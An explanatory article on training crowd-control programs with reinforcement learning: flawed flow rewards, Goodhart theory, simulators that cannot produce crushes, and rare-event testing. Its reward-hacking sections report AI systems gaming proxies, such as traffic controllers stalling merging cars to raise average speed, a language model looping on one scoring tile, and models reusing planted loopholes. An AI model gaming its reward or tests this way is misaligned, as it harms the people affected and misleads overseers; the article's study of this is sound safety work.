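Most of the programs that researchers have trained to control crowds have much simpler objectives than keeping every pen and every street within its own limit. Alolyan, Wang and Alonayzan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers*, trained a program to move the barriers that regulate crowds of pilgrims. They point out that fixed barriers often make people stop and bunch up, even when the barriers successfully control the overall flow. Nobody has a collection of ideal layouts for a program to copy, so theirs learns by trial and error in a simulation.

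### How the barrier program learns

The set-up works like this:

1. The researchers take an image of a real crowd and mark the walkable ground, the obstacles and the barriers. A neural network finds people's heads.
2. They build a simulation from the image, in which each head becomes a pedestrian with a starting position and a destination.
3. The program receives the number of pedestrians, the position of every barrier, and the position and speed of every pedestrian.
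4. It shifts and rotates each pair of barriers.
5. The simulated crowd walks on, and the program receives a reward.
6. A learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic adjusts the program so that moves leading to higher rewards become more likely. Then steps 3 to 6 repeat.

The reward is

r = −[λs × R_stop + λv × (1 − v̄/vmax)]

R_stop is the share of pedestrians who have stopped, v̄ is the average speed of all pedestrians, and vmax is their ideal walking speed. The weights λs and λv (lambda) add up to 1 and determine how much stopping and slowness matter. The paper doesn't give their values. If a tenth of the crowd has stopped and the average speed is 90% of the ideal, both terms equal 0.1 before weighting, so the reward is −0.1 whatever the weights. The best possible reward is 0, when everyone walks at the ideal speed, and the worst is −1, when nobody moves.

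The researchers trained the program on crowds of 100 to 700 and also tested it on sizes outside that range, from 10 people to 1,500. They compared its layouts with the original barriers from the image, with all barriers open and with all barriers closed. These are the averages and standard deviations:

| Layout | Share of people stopped | Normalised speed | Throughput (people per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
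| Original barriers | 0.104 ± 0.076 | 0.887 ± 0.223 | 4.604 ± 2.966 |
| All open | 0.035 ± 0.023 | 1.000 ± 0.134 | 5.447 ± 3.544 |
| All closed | 0.642 ± 0.075 | 0.304 ± 0.097 | 1.991 ± 1.287 |
| Learned by the program | 0.072 ± 0.075 | 0.942 ± 0.155 | 5.098 ± 3.302 |

Compared with the original barriers, the program raised throughput by 11% and speed by 6%, and reduced the share of stopped people by 31%. The standard deviations are larger than these differences, but much of that spread probably comes from averaging over very different crowd sizes.

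### The layout with the best score has no working barriers

Fewer people stop and the average speed is higher with all barriers open than with the learned layout. The reward depends only on these two measures, so the open layout scores higher under any weights. With equal weights and normalised speed taken as v̄/vmax, the rewards are about −0.02 for the open layout, −0.07 for the learned one, −0.11 for the original and −0.67 for the closed one.

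Alolyan and colleagues acknowledge that the open layout has better flow figures, but add that removing every barrier would defeat the purpose of regulating how the crowd moves. In their introduction, they describe the reward as preserving this regulation, but the formula has no term for it.

Something other than the reward must therefore have kept the barriers working. The most likely explanation is that the program can shift and rotate barriers but cannot remove them. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't say how far a barrier can move. Another possibility is that training ended before the program found the open layout or something close to it. In that case, longer training would weaken the regulation further, even though the training curves would appear to show progress.

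The results don't show which explanation is right. On all three measures, the learned layout is roughly halfway between the original barriers and no barriers. Some of the improvement may come from removing pointless stops, which is what the researchers wanted, and some may come from regulating less. To separate the two, they would need to measure conditions in whatever the barriers are there to protect, such as the number of people in the area beyond them. The learned layout lets through about half a person more per second than the original, or 30 a minute, which is an improvement unless the barriers were there to keep the area beyond from filling up.

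The researchers write that their findings come from a simulated environment and don't establish real-world performance, and that other physical scenes would need broader testing. They have yet to calibrate the simulation so that distances in the image correspond to metres on the ground. Until they do, nobody can say how many people per square metre the program dealt with.

### Fifty trapped people barely change the score

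Both terms in the reward are averages over the whole crowd. Suppose 1,500 people are walking at full speed and 50 of them become trapped against a barrier. The share of people stopped rises by 50/1,500, or 3.3 percentage points, and average speed falls by 3.3%. Because the weights on the two terms add up to 1, the reward drops by 0.033 whatever the weights are.

The learned barrier layout improved on the original by 0.032 in the stopping term and 0.055 in the speed term. A layout that made the same gains but also trapped 50 people would score about the same as the original if the score counted only stopping, and higher if it gave speed even a modest weight.

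Averaging over time makes the drop even smaller. If the 50 people are trapped for five minutes of a one-hour simulation, the average reward for the hour falls by less than 0.003. The drop also shrinks as the crowd grows, even though a crush is more likely in a larger crowd. Fifty trapped people would lower the reward by 0.5 in a crowd of 100 but by only 0.005 in a crowd of 10,000.

The reward also falls by the same amount for each person who has stopped, whether they are waiting comfortably at a barrier with a metre of space on each side or pinned against it. Holding people back to protect a crowded place further on makes them stop, so the program loses points for one of the most useful things a controller can do.

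### Rewards that count people on platforms

Railway researchers have come closer to rewarding safety, probably because operators already worry about full platforms. In *Reinforcement learning approach for coordinated passenger inflow control of urban rail transit*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2018) trained a program to decide how many passengers to let into each station on a Shanghai metro line at peak hours, with the stated aim of minimising the risk to passengers. In simulation, the program reduced that risk by leaving passengers stranded on platforms less often. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) covers this kind of controller, which takes account of demand and of the capacity of trains and platforms.

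Stranding is a better proxy than throughput because it increases when a platform fills faster than the trains can empty it. But passengers held at the street entrance aren't stranded on a platform, so a program scored only on stranding could improve its score by moving the queue outside.

In a metro, limiting how many people enter can raise throughput. *Optimal congestion control strategies for near-capacity urban metros* (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2020) simulated a busy line with three stations. When too many people got on and off at the third station, trains stood there for longer and the trains behind them had to queue. The gaps between trains grew, so more passengers were waiting for each one, which lengthened the stops again. Without any control, 39 trains got through in an hour. Limiting boarding and alighting at that station to 9.75 passengers a second raised the number to 43,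 and a limit of 9.65 raised it to 47.

A program rewarded for trains per hour would therefore learn to restrict entry, and the platform would be safer as a side effect. Restricting entry improves both flow and safety here because overcrowding delays the trains. The limit has to be precise, though, since setting it just one passenger per ten seconds too high loses four trains an hour. The simulation also doesn't follow the passengers who are kept out.

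*A Mobile Data Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) includes crowding directly in the reward. It studies the main station in Xi'an, China, where passengers were stuck after floods cut the railway through Zhengzhou in July 2021. One part of the program decides every five minutes whether to send out a train, based on the number of people in the station and the trains available. The other part chooses the route and the stops.

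At each step the program gains a point for every passenger a train carries away, and a bonus for filling the seats. It loses a point for every person in the station and for every passenger who gives up and goes home. It also loses a little for delays, and 500 points for sending a train too soon after another on the same route. At the end of the day the program loses extra points if the station was ever overcrowded, which the researchers define as more than 1,600 people inside. This penalty equals the highest number of people reached, so it jumps from zero at a peak of 1,600 to 1,601 points at a peak of 1,601.

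This penalty improves on the barrier reward because it depends on the worst moment of the day, so hours of normal operation can't dilute it as they would in an average. But the limit is a headcount, set at 75% of the highest number in the researchers' data, rather than a density. A crowd of 1,600 means one person per square metre in a hall of 1,600 square metres, but four per square metre in a hall of 400. Even in the larger hall, they could all be standing in front of one gate.

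The trained program met more than 62% of demand with 61% of the original trains and never exceeded the limit of 1,600. This is encouraging for a rescheduling system, but it shows that the station was safe only if that limit was right.

### Rewards for getting people out quickly

The usual goal in evacuation research is to get everyone out as fast as possible. Klepach, Nuzhin and colleagues (2025), in *An effective control of large systems of active particles*, trained a simulated robot to lead people out of a dark or smoky room. The robot earns between 15 and 25 points for each person who enters a zone around the exit, with more points for earlier arrivals, and loses one point for every time step. Rewarding the robot only at the end would have made learning very hard, because it would almost never have received feedback.

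The reward has no term for crowding, and adding one would have little effect. The simulated people walk at constant speed in the average direction of their neighbours and the robot. They have no body size and don't push each other away, so two hundred of them can pass through the same point at once. Within the exit zone they head straight for the door. The fastest strategy in the simulation is to bring everyone to the exit together, which at a real door would produce the arches and squeezing described earlier. The work is better read as a study of steering a swarm with one leader, which is how the researchers present much of it.

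*An Optimized Evacuation Plan for an Active-Shooter Situation Constrained by Network Capacity* (Lavalle-Rivera, Ramesh and Chakraborty, 2025) describes a program whose reward does account for deaths. The program plans routes out of a school during an armed attack. It receives a large reward when a person reaches an exit and an equally large penalty when the attacker kills someone. For every other step, it gains a point if the person moves closer to an exit or to a place at least as well protected, and loses a point otherwise.

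Crowding affects which routes are available. Each room, corridor and door has a capacity, and a single door admits two people a second. If two people are already going through, the program has to send the next person another way or have them wait. In the simulations, accounting for capacity reduced casualties by 34% compared with the researchers' earlier planner, which ignored it, and roughly halved the number of people at the main bottlenecks.

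The researchers could put deaths in the reward because a simulated attacker kills people often enough for the program to learn from it. The reward counts only those deaths, and nobody in the simulation dies from being crushed, so the program avoids crowded doors only as far as the capacities require. Two people a second is at least a cautious figure, because students in the Navarra experiment got through a 75-centimetre door at about three a second without pushing.

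One study of a learning system, *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), does state its crowd densities, so it is included in the table below. However, its system steers a robot through a crowd and does not control the crowd itself. The study tested the robot among 11 to 21 simulated pedestrians in an arena of 3 by 3 metres.

| System | Main objective | Safety term | Highest density tested |
|---|---|---|---|
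| Barriers for pilgrims (Alolyan and colleagues) | Few stops, high average speed | None | Not stated; up to 1,500 people |
| Metro entry (Jiang and colleagues) | Low risk to passengers | Stranded passengers | None in the abstract |
| Trains from a crowded station (Liu and colleagues) | Carry passengers, fill trains, avoid delay | Number in the station, with a penalty above 1,600 | Crowding measured as a headcount |
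| Robot evacuation leader (Klepach and colleagues) | Fast exit | None | Not meaningful, since people have no size |
| Routes during an attack (Lavalle-Rivera and colleagues) | Reach an exit alive | Deaths from the attacker; capacity of rooms and doors | Crowding measured against capacities |
| Robot moving through a crowd (*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*) | Reach a goal without collisions | Collisions | 2.33 people per square metre |

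The table lists a density for only one system. That density is well below the 4 people per square metre at which the crowd in Pamplona began to move in circles, and less than half the average at Mina. Without densities for the other systems, a safety engineer would not know which crowds their results apply to.

### What happens when the program gets better at its job?

Reward hacking occurs when a program earns a high reward by exploiting a gap between the reward and what its designers wanted. A weak program with a poor reward may do no harm, because it isn't good enough to find the strategies that score well but work badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), one of the first systematic studies of reward hacking, tested what happens as programs become more capable.

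One study built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: road traffic, a response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and a video game. It trained programs of different sizes on each reward and then scored them on the true objective. In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the programs became more capable. In four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size, so results from smaller programs were a poor guide to how larger ones would behave.

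The traffic task resembles crowd control most closely. Cars from a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway, and the program controls some of them. The true objective includes a short average journey time, which the flawed reward replaces with a nearly identical-sounding goal, a high average speed. Small programs let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and kept them there. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but average journey time got much worse because some people never arrived.

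In a made-up example, 20 cars are driving at 25 metres per second and another is waiting on the slip road to merge. If it merges, all 21 slow to 22 metres per second, so the average speed is 22. If it stays stopped on the slip road, the average is higher, at (20 × 25 + 0)/21, or about 23.8.

The barrier reward penalises stopping as well as low average speed, but it can still favour blocking the car. With 25 metres per second as the ideal speed, the penalty for letting the car merge is 0.12 × λv, because nobody stops and everyone is 12% too slow. The penalty for blocking it is 0.048, because one car in 21 has stopped and the average speed is 4.8% too low. Blocking therefore scores better whenever λv is more than about 0.4. For pilgrims, the equivalent would be holding a small side stream behind a barrier indefinitely so that the main stream can walk at full speed.

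In another version of the traffic task, the flawed reward measured speed only near the merge, and again the more capable programs did worse on the true objective. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The same problem occurred at Hillsborough, where the pressure at the turnstiles eased as the pens filled.

The pairing of average speed with journey time was unusually bad because it was the only one in which the flawed reward and the true objective were negatively correlated. But reward hacking also occurred where the correlation was strongly positive. An engineer who finds that flow and safety usually rise together on ordinary days therefore can't conclude that flow is safe to maximise.

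Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad programs by comparing their actions with those of a smaller program that people had checked. They measured how often each detector ranked a bad program as more suspicious than a good one. For the average-speed reward, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Errors with heavy tails

Theorists have tried to work out when pushing harder on a proxy stops helping. They usually start by writing the proxy as

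score = true value + error

A program that searches for high scores finds options with a high true value, a large error in their favour, or both. Which is more likely depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, which is light-tailed, an error of more than six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than three. If errors are heavy-tailed, doubling the size might make an error only four times rarer, so an extremely high score most likely comes from one extreme error.

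In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a sharp version of this for errors that are independent of the true value. In one of their models of optimisation, the program accepts only options that score above a rising threshold. If the error is light-tailed, the average true value of the accepted options can grow without limit. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, that average returns to what it would have been without selection, even though the scores keep going up.

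Extra optimisation can therefore be useless, but it can also be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases weak and strong Goodhart, and show that the tail of the error determines which occurs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern as a progression in which optimisation stays useful when the true value has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier in comparison.

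The assumption of independence is a poor fit for crowds. Flow doesn't misjudge safety at random. It is most misleading in particular conditions, for example when people push at a wide door and get out faster because of it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied what happens when the error and the true value are linked. In one of their examples, large errors tend to occur where the true value is small. As the score rises, the expected true value falls towards zero, approximately as

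(1 / score)^(b − 1)

where b describes the tail of the error, and a larger b means a lighter tail. At a score of 10, the expected true value is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4. In this example a lighter tail does more damage, the opposite of what the simpler theory suggests. An engineer would need to know when the errors happen as well as how large they get.

None of these theorems applies directly to the barrier program. Its reward stays between −1 and 0, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the runaway scores in their result, so no layout can earn an enormous score through a freak error. But the harm from a crush has no such bound. The reward would be almost the same whether 50 people were briefly stuck or 50 people died, so it would barely discourage a disaster, though it wouldn't particularly encourage one. The program would choose a slightly faster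 layout even if it were much more dangerous.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Newer AI systems still exploit flawed rewards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on small grid games that researchers designed in 2017 to test safety. Each game has a visible score, and some also have a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In one game, a boat is supposed to go around a track and collects points from arrow tiles on the way. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, ended up repeatedly moving onto one arrow tile and back off. Rewarding total movement in the Pamplona square would risk the same kind of mistake.

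The researchers hadn't told the models the aim of the game, so the result counts less against them. When they told a different model to complete laps, it improved a lot but still did worse than a stronger model that had worked out the aim by itself.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible score. The visible score rose, while the hidden one stayed level or fell. They think the models were already good enough to find a strategy that scored well early, and that they settled on it before discovering the safer one. Using larger models and encouraging exploration didn't solve the problem. This suggests that training a crowd controller more on a flow reward is unlikely to produce safe behaviour by accident.

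Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. In tasks where models could use software tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling such figures from different tests, but it highlights one fairly clean comparison, between R1-Zero and its sibling DeepSeek-V3. V3 did not have R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and its rate was only 0.6%. This suggests that the training increased the hacking, though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

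What a model does after finding a loophole may matter more than how often it finds one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text games and let models play one game after another while remembering the earlier ones. Two of the five models never used a loophole in this set-up. The other three often needed several games to find one, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. A controller that behaved like this might pass a short trial and then repeat the same bad gate setting every evening.

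In these experiments, language models played games and did office-style tasks, and a barrier program is far simpler. The results are evidence of how training on a flawed reward tends to go, but not of how often a gate controller would go wrong.

### Would a short list of actions be enough?

An engineer might reply that this matters little for a program that can only open and close a gate, because it can't tamper with its sensors or invent a strange strategy, and at worst it will choose the wrong setting.

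Some evidence supports this. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues rounded the program's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the flawed reward stayed about the same but the true score fell, so coarse control limited the damage. The barrier study also supports this if the barriers kept working because their set of moves was limited.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward. If a program may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, such as a reward that never changes or one that ranks every behaviour exactly as the true reward does. If the program must choose from a finite list, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

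The owner of a cleaning robot might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a choice of rooms that earns more reward never leaves the owner worse off. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists for a finite list, but it doesn't show that flow is one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also argues that the standard is too strict, and that a definition of reward hacking should include a threshold below which the true outcome counts as bad. A threshold makes sense for crowds, because occasionally making people wait an extra minute is acceptable as long as the program never lets them be crushed.

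The larger difficulty is that a simple action can do great harm. Opening one gate without closing off the tunnel was enough to cause the Hillsborough disaster. In the barrier simulation, closing everything left 64% of the crowd standing still. A short list of actions rules out bizarre strategies, but crowd disasters usually involve an ordinary action at the wrong time.

Timing also multiplies the options to check. If a program can switch a gate between two settings once a minute, there are 2^60 possible schedules in an hour, or about a billion billion, which is too many to test. An engineer can instead allow only a few schedules, such as three approved layouts with a minimum time between changes, and test each one against many different crowds. For dense crowds, most of that testing has to happen in a simulator, so it is useful only if the simulator can produce a crush.

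## Can a simulator teach a controller about crushes?

A program that learns by trial and error has to train in a simulator, since nobody would let it practise on a real crowd. The barrier program, for instance, trained on simulated crowds of 100 to 700 people. What a program can learn about crushes depends on the simulator's equations for how people move, and most of those equations describe people who are trying not to touch each other.

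### Three ways to simulate a crowd

Force-based models calculate each person's acceleration from the forces on them. In the social force model, described earlier for the arches at narrow doors, these are the person's own drive and the repulsion from neighbours and walls. Each neighbour repels with a force of

A × exp(−gap / B)

Here A is the force when two bodies just touch, and B sets how fast it fades as the gap between them widens. With the usual B of 8 centimetres, the force halves every 5.5 centimetres, and at half a metre it has fallen to 0.2% of A. Sticco, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *A re-examination of the role of friction* that this doesn't fit how people behave in moderately busy places, where they like to keep about half a metre apart.

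This repulsion stands for a wish to keep one's distance. Versions for dense crowds add forces between bodies that touch, including friction:

friction = κ × overlap × sliding speed

The overlap is how far two simulated bodies extend into each other, and κ (kappa) is usually 240,000 kilograms per metre per second. Two people who overlap by 1 centimetre and slide past each other at 10 centimetres per second therefore exert a friction force of 240,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 240 newtons on each other.

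Velocity-based models don't calculate forces. For each person, the program rules out the velocities that would soon lead to a collision and picks the remaining one closest to the velocity the person wants. This works well when there is space, but in a packed crowd almost every velocity leads to a collision, and the model has no rule for what happens when one person leans on another.

Continuum models treat the crowd as a fluid. They do the same sum as the earlier example of the 20-metre approach, inflow minus outflow, for every small patch of floor. In a well-known version by the mathematician Roger Hughes, people also choose the quickest route to the exit, and the time it takes to cross a metre of floor is proportional to

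1 / (1 − density / maximum density)

Crossing takes twice as long at half the maximum density as on an empty floor, and ten times as long at 90% of the maximum. At the maximum density, the crossing time is infinite, which makes the equations hard to solve.

*A Coupled Prediction-Correction Hughes' Model for Congested Crowd Motion* (Ennaji, Igbida and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way round this, called hard congestion. The program first moves everyone towards the exit. If any patch of floor then holds more than the maximum number of people, a correction step shifts the surplus elsewhere with as little total movement as possible. With the maximum set at Weidmann's 5.4 people per square metre, no gate setting could produce the 9 per square metre seen in Pamplona, because the correction would remove the overcrowding first. The paper's own model replaces the hard cap with a pressure that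 builds up gradually, but density still stays below a maximum.

### What a flat disc cannot do

Most models represent people as flat shapes. Early models used points and discs, and later ones used ellipses or sets of three circles that leave room for the shoulders. Flat shapes are still normal. *A Social Force Model of the Evacuation from a Big Box Store* (Buxton, 2026) uses ellipses for most shoppers and irregular polygons for wheelchair users. A flat shape can slow down or change direction, but it can't tip over because it has no height.

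A standing person is more like an upside-down pendulum, with most of the weight high above a small base. Balance researchers predict whether somebody can stay put from where their centre of mass is and how fast it is moving:

balance point = position of the centre of mass + speed / 3.1

The balance point is the horizontal position of a person's centre of mass, in metres, plus its speed in metres per second divided by 3.1, a figure that applies when the centre of mass is about a metre above the ground. If the balance point moves beyond the feet, the person has to take a step or hold on to something. A shove that sets someone moving at 0.5 metres per second carries the point 16 centimetres forward, roughly to the toes or just past them. On an open floor the person takes a step, but at 9 people per square metre there is no room to do so.

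Falls play a large part in crushes. According to the 2025 review by Chatagnon and colleagues, witness statements from the Love Parade contain 32 references to falling. In the study that introduced their legs-and-body model, Chatagnon and colleagues note that an existing model of people toppling like dominoes covers only a single line of people.

Flat models also handle force badly. Discs that only avoid each other never touch, so a push at the back of the crowd can't reach the front. Discs with contact forces do pass a push along, but they can't brace, put out an arm or step back as people do, and these reactions can weaken a push, strengthen it or redirect it. Another concern in the review is wedging, in which bodies lock together so tightly that nobody can move. According to the review, there is no known published measurement of when this begins.

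Even a model that measures pressure can miss suffocation, the most common cause of death in crowd crushes. *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress* calculates pressure from the momentum that moving people deliver to the walls. The model needs added rules to keep everyone moving, because otherwise the simulated crowd would settle and the pressure would drop to zero, whereas people in a real crowd can suffocate even when nobody is moving.

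### Attempts to simulate very dense crowds

In 2007, *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* called it "still an unresolved challenge" to simulate the change from smooth flow to stop-and-go waves and then to turbulence. Yu and Johansson (2007), in *Modeling Crowd Turbulence by Many-Particle Simulations*, tried to do it by making people react much more strongly when squeezed. For a neighbour straight ahead, their repulsion in newtons is

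160 × exp[−d / 0.31 + (0.45 / d)²]

where d is the distance in metres between the centres of the two people. At 9 people per square metre, neighbours on a regular grid are 33 centimetres apart and the force is about 340 newtons. If they move 3 centimetres closer, it jumps to about 580. Without the squared term it would rise only from 55 to 61. Small shifts in a packed crowd therefore turn into violent ones, which spread.

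Yu and Johansson simulated two streams of people merging, as at Mina, and compared the results with the Mina footage. The flow at high density matched, as did statistics on how abruptly velocities changed and how much they differed from place to place. Yu and Johansson assumed that the simulated people could not fall.

A few years later, Moussaïd, Helbing and Theraulaz (2011) reported in *How simple rules determine pedestrian behavior and crowd disasters* that a model built on simple rules of behaviour agrees very well with measurements from the disaster footage. In a similar simulation described in *Saving Human Lives*, shoves twice as long are 3.9 times rarer, compared with 4.0 times rarer at Mina. The match is close, but other models can also match a single statistic.

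In *Continuum Modeling of Crowd Turbulence* (2014), Golas, Narain and Lin objected that Yu and Johansson's simulated crowd never broke up into groups moving together, as turbulent crowds do, and that the rule-based crowd did not match the crowd pressure measured at Mina. Their model treats the crowd as a continuum with friction. Above 3.5 people per square metre, people start to push away from crowded areas and friction sets in. The friction coefficient rises from 0 at that density to 0.75 at 5.5 people per square metre. Neighbouring parts of the crowd hold together until the sideways force between them exceeds a limit, then slip suddenly.

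Golas and colleagues simulated 4,400 to 6,800 people in a layout like the one at Mina. Crowd pressure passed the danger threshold of 0.02/s² at about 7 people per square metre, compared with about 5.5 in a layout like the Love Parade ramp. With friction switched off, the Mina layout produced no turbulence at any point.

The researchers compared walking speeds and crowd pressure with the published Mina results, and the swaying on the ramp with ten seconds of a documentary. They assumed the value of 0.75, and they say a lack of detailed data kept them from testing the underlying forces. For Duisburg, they may also have tried to reproduce the wrong pattern, since they were aiming for chaotic motion and the later analysis of the festival footage found regular orbits.

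### How much depends on friction?

Sticco and colleagues show that what a controller learns from a simulator can change greatly with one uncertain number, the friction. They simulated people walking along a corridor 28 metres long at densities of up to 9 per square metre. With the usual friction, in corridors more than about 15 metres wide, flow kept rising up to the highest density. A program trained in this simulator to maximise flow would learn that a denser crowd is always better.

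The researchers then made friction ten times stronger. Flow fell once density passed about 5 people per square metre, as it had at Mina. The crowd also locked together at a lower density than with normal friction, with nearly everyone in one connected cluster at 5 people per square metre. In a separate test with 225 people leaving a room, the stronger friction made the evacuation up to about nine times longer when people pushed hard.

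The study's only real data are the Mina measurements, and the researchers aimed to match the general shape of the curve. Slower reactions would produce a similar shape, so the match can't show that stronger friction is the right correction. Friction between people in a crowd has no agreed value. The simulations stop at 9 people per square metre because the researchers "excluded injuring situations".

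### Simulated people who can fall

*RESCUE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated person a three-dimensional body with 24 parts, each with a sensor for contact force. A version of the social force model sets the person's desired speed, a program trained to walk moves the legs, and a physics engine calculates whether the person stays upright. The researchers set the walking speeds of five groups, from young adults to disabled people, to match published figures.

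Liu and colleagues then had 50 simulated people evacuate four scenes, ten times each. There were 12.26 falls on average, compared with 18.55 for an animation program adapted to the same task, and 84% of people got out, compared with 60%. They count the lower number of falls as an improvement, but they don't compare either number with how often real people fall, and 12 falls among 50 people leaving a building would be extraordinary.

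Trampling in the simulations got worse when the corridor held more people or was narrower. The direction of this effect is right, but its size must also be roughly right to train a controller. A controller trained in these simulations might become far too cautious, or might learn to prevent falls that only the simulated legs are prone to.

### A penalty that never applies

Suppose an engineer deducts 10,000 points from the program's score for each death in the station concourse, and this is exactly the right penalty. The program trains on 50,000 simulated evenings in which people are flat discs that can't die. The penalty is never applied, so a penalty of a million points, or none at all, would lead to the same training. The program learns to keep the gate open, like the program rewarded only for throughput. The training log shows 50,000 evenings without a death, which a station manager could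 easily mistake for evidence that the program is safe.

The engineer could penalise a warning sign instead, such as a density above 4 or a crowd pressure above 0.02/s². This doesn't help if the simulator can't produce the warning sign either. A continuum model with a low density cap never reaches that density, and the Golas model without friction never becomes turbulent.

Before training starts, the engineer can easily test the simulator by running a gate setting known to be bad, such as leaving the gate open for 400 seconds with a slow exit, and seeing whether the penalty applies. If it doesn't, training can't teach the program to avoid that setting. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the simulator may get that one case right and others wrong.

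### How many safe events does it take?

Even in a perfect simulator, crushes would be rare if the simulated events were like real ones. If the risk of a crush were 1% per event, an operator would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of running 300 events without one. An operator with that record can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 1% per event, but at a venue with 100 events a year, that still allows an average of about one crush a year. Similarly, 100 annual opening ceremonies in Pamplona without a crush would rule out only risks above about 3% per ceremony. Both calculations assume that every event is alike, but few venues stay the same for a century.

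Estimating a small risk takes many more runs than ruling out a large one. If the true risk is p and an engineer simulates N events, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1 / √(p × N)

If each simulated run has a probability p of producing a crush, the expected number of crushes in N runs is p × N. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires an expected 100 crushes, which takes a million runs if the risk is 1 in 10,000.

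| Risk per event | Events without a crush needed to rule out a higher risk (95% confidence) | Simulated events needed to estimate the risk to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

The more realistically a simulator represents bodies, the harder it is to run enough events to test a controller for rare crushes. *RESCUE* can simulate hundreds of people in real time, so a one-hour event takes about an hour. Simulating a million such events would take one computer 114 years, and the engineer would have to start again after every change to the controller. Training also requires many events. If the risk of a crush is 1 in 10,000, a program that practises on 10,000 events has a 37% chance of never encountering one.

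### Making rare crushes common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose crushes in a simulated station happen only when three independent conditions coincide: a cancelled train (1 evening in 10), a broken escalator (1 in 20) and a locked exit (1 in 50). The risk of a crush on a given evening is then 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000.

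1. The engineer changes the simulator so that each of the three happens on half of all evenings. All three now coincide on one evening in eight.
2. The engineer runs 700 evenings and gets about 88 crushes.
3. Each crush counts for only 0.0008 of a crush, because its combination of conditions is that much less likely in reality (1/10,000 divided by 1/8).
4. Adding up the weighted crushes and dividing by 700 gives about 0.0001, the correct risk, with a typical error of 10%.

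Seven hundred runs replace a million, and with *RESCUE* they would take 29 days on one computer. But the engineer in this example already knew what causes a crush. If an alarming announcement could also cause one, and the engineer did not think to make such announcements more frequent in the simulation, the 700 runs might not include any of them. The estimate would then be too low, and its calculated error would be misleadingly small.

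Adaptive stress testing helps when nobody knows what causes the crushes. Engineers developed it to test systems that keep aircraft from colliding. A second program controls chance events in the simulation, such as when trains are late, how many people arrive and who stumbles. It gets a large reward for causing a crush and a penalty for each unlikely event it chooses, with larger penalties for less likely events. Over many runs it learns to find the most plausible ways for the controller to fail. Engineers can then fix these failures and test again. The method lists failures but doesn't estimate the probability of a crush, and an empty list may only mean that the second program didn't search well enough.

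Importance sampling and stress testing search more efficiently, but only among events the simulator can produce. If simulated people can't be crushed, importance sampling will give a very precise estimate of zero, and the stress test will find either nothing or a failure caused by some oddity in the equations. When a change in assumed friction can make an evacuation nine times longer, reducing the sampling error from 10% to 1% is a poor use of computer time. It would be better to test the same controller at several friction values and in more than one kind of model, and to distrust any gate setting that looks safe in only one kind of model.

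### Can near misses fill the gap?

Near misses are much more common than deaths. In 2007, Helbing and colleagues wrote that people experience crowd turbulence in "hundreds of crowd-intensive events each year", and only a few of those events can have ended in disaster. An operator who records each time density or crowd pressure passes a warning level may have dozens of cases to learn from in a season.

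The catch is in the arithmetic. The risk of a crush is

chance of a near miss × chance that a near miss becomes a crush

Suppose the 300 safe events included 30 near misses. The first factor, the rate of near misses, is then about 10%. The second, the chance that a near miss becomes a crush, could still be as high as 9.5%, because the operator has only 30 near misses without a crush to judge from. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 0.95%, practically the same as before. Counting near misses at one venue therefore adds almost nothing to what the operator knows about the risk of death there.

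Operators could pool data on the second factor from many venues, but the outcomes in Pamplona and Mina show how much it varies. Some near misses also ended well only because somebody stepped in, as officers did at the Hillsborough tunnel in 1988. A program trained on these cases without a record of the intervention would classify the situation as harmless.

Near misses are more useful for comparing two ways of running the same venue. If one gate schedule leads to 30 near misses in 300 events and another leads to 15 in the same number, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the operator can learn this within a season or two without waiting for deaths. The comparison is fair only if the second schedule hasn't moved the crowding to a street without cameras.

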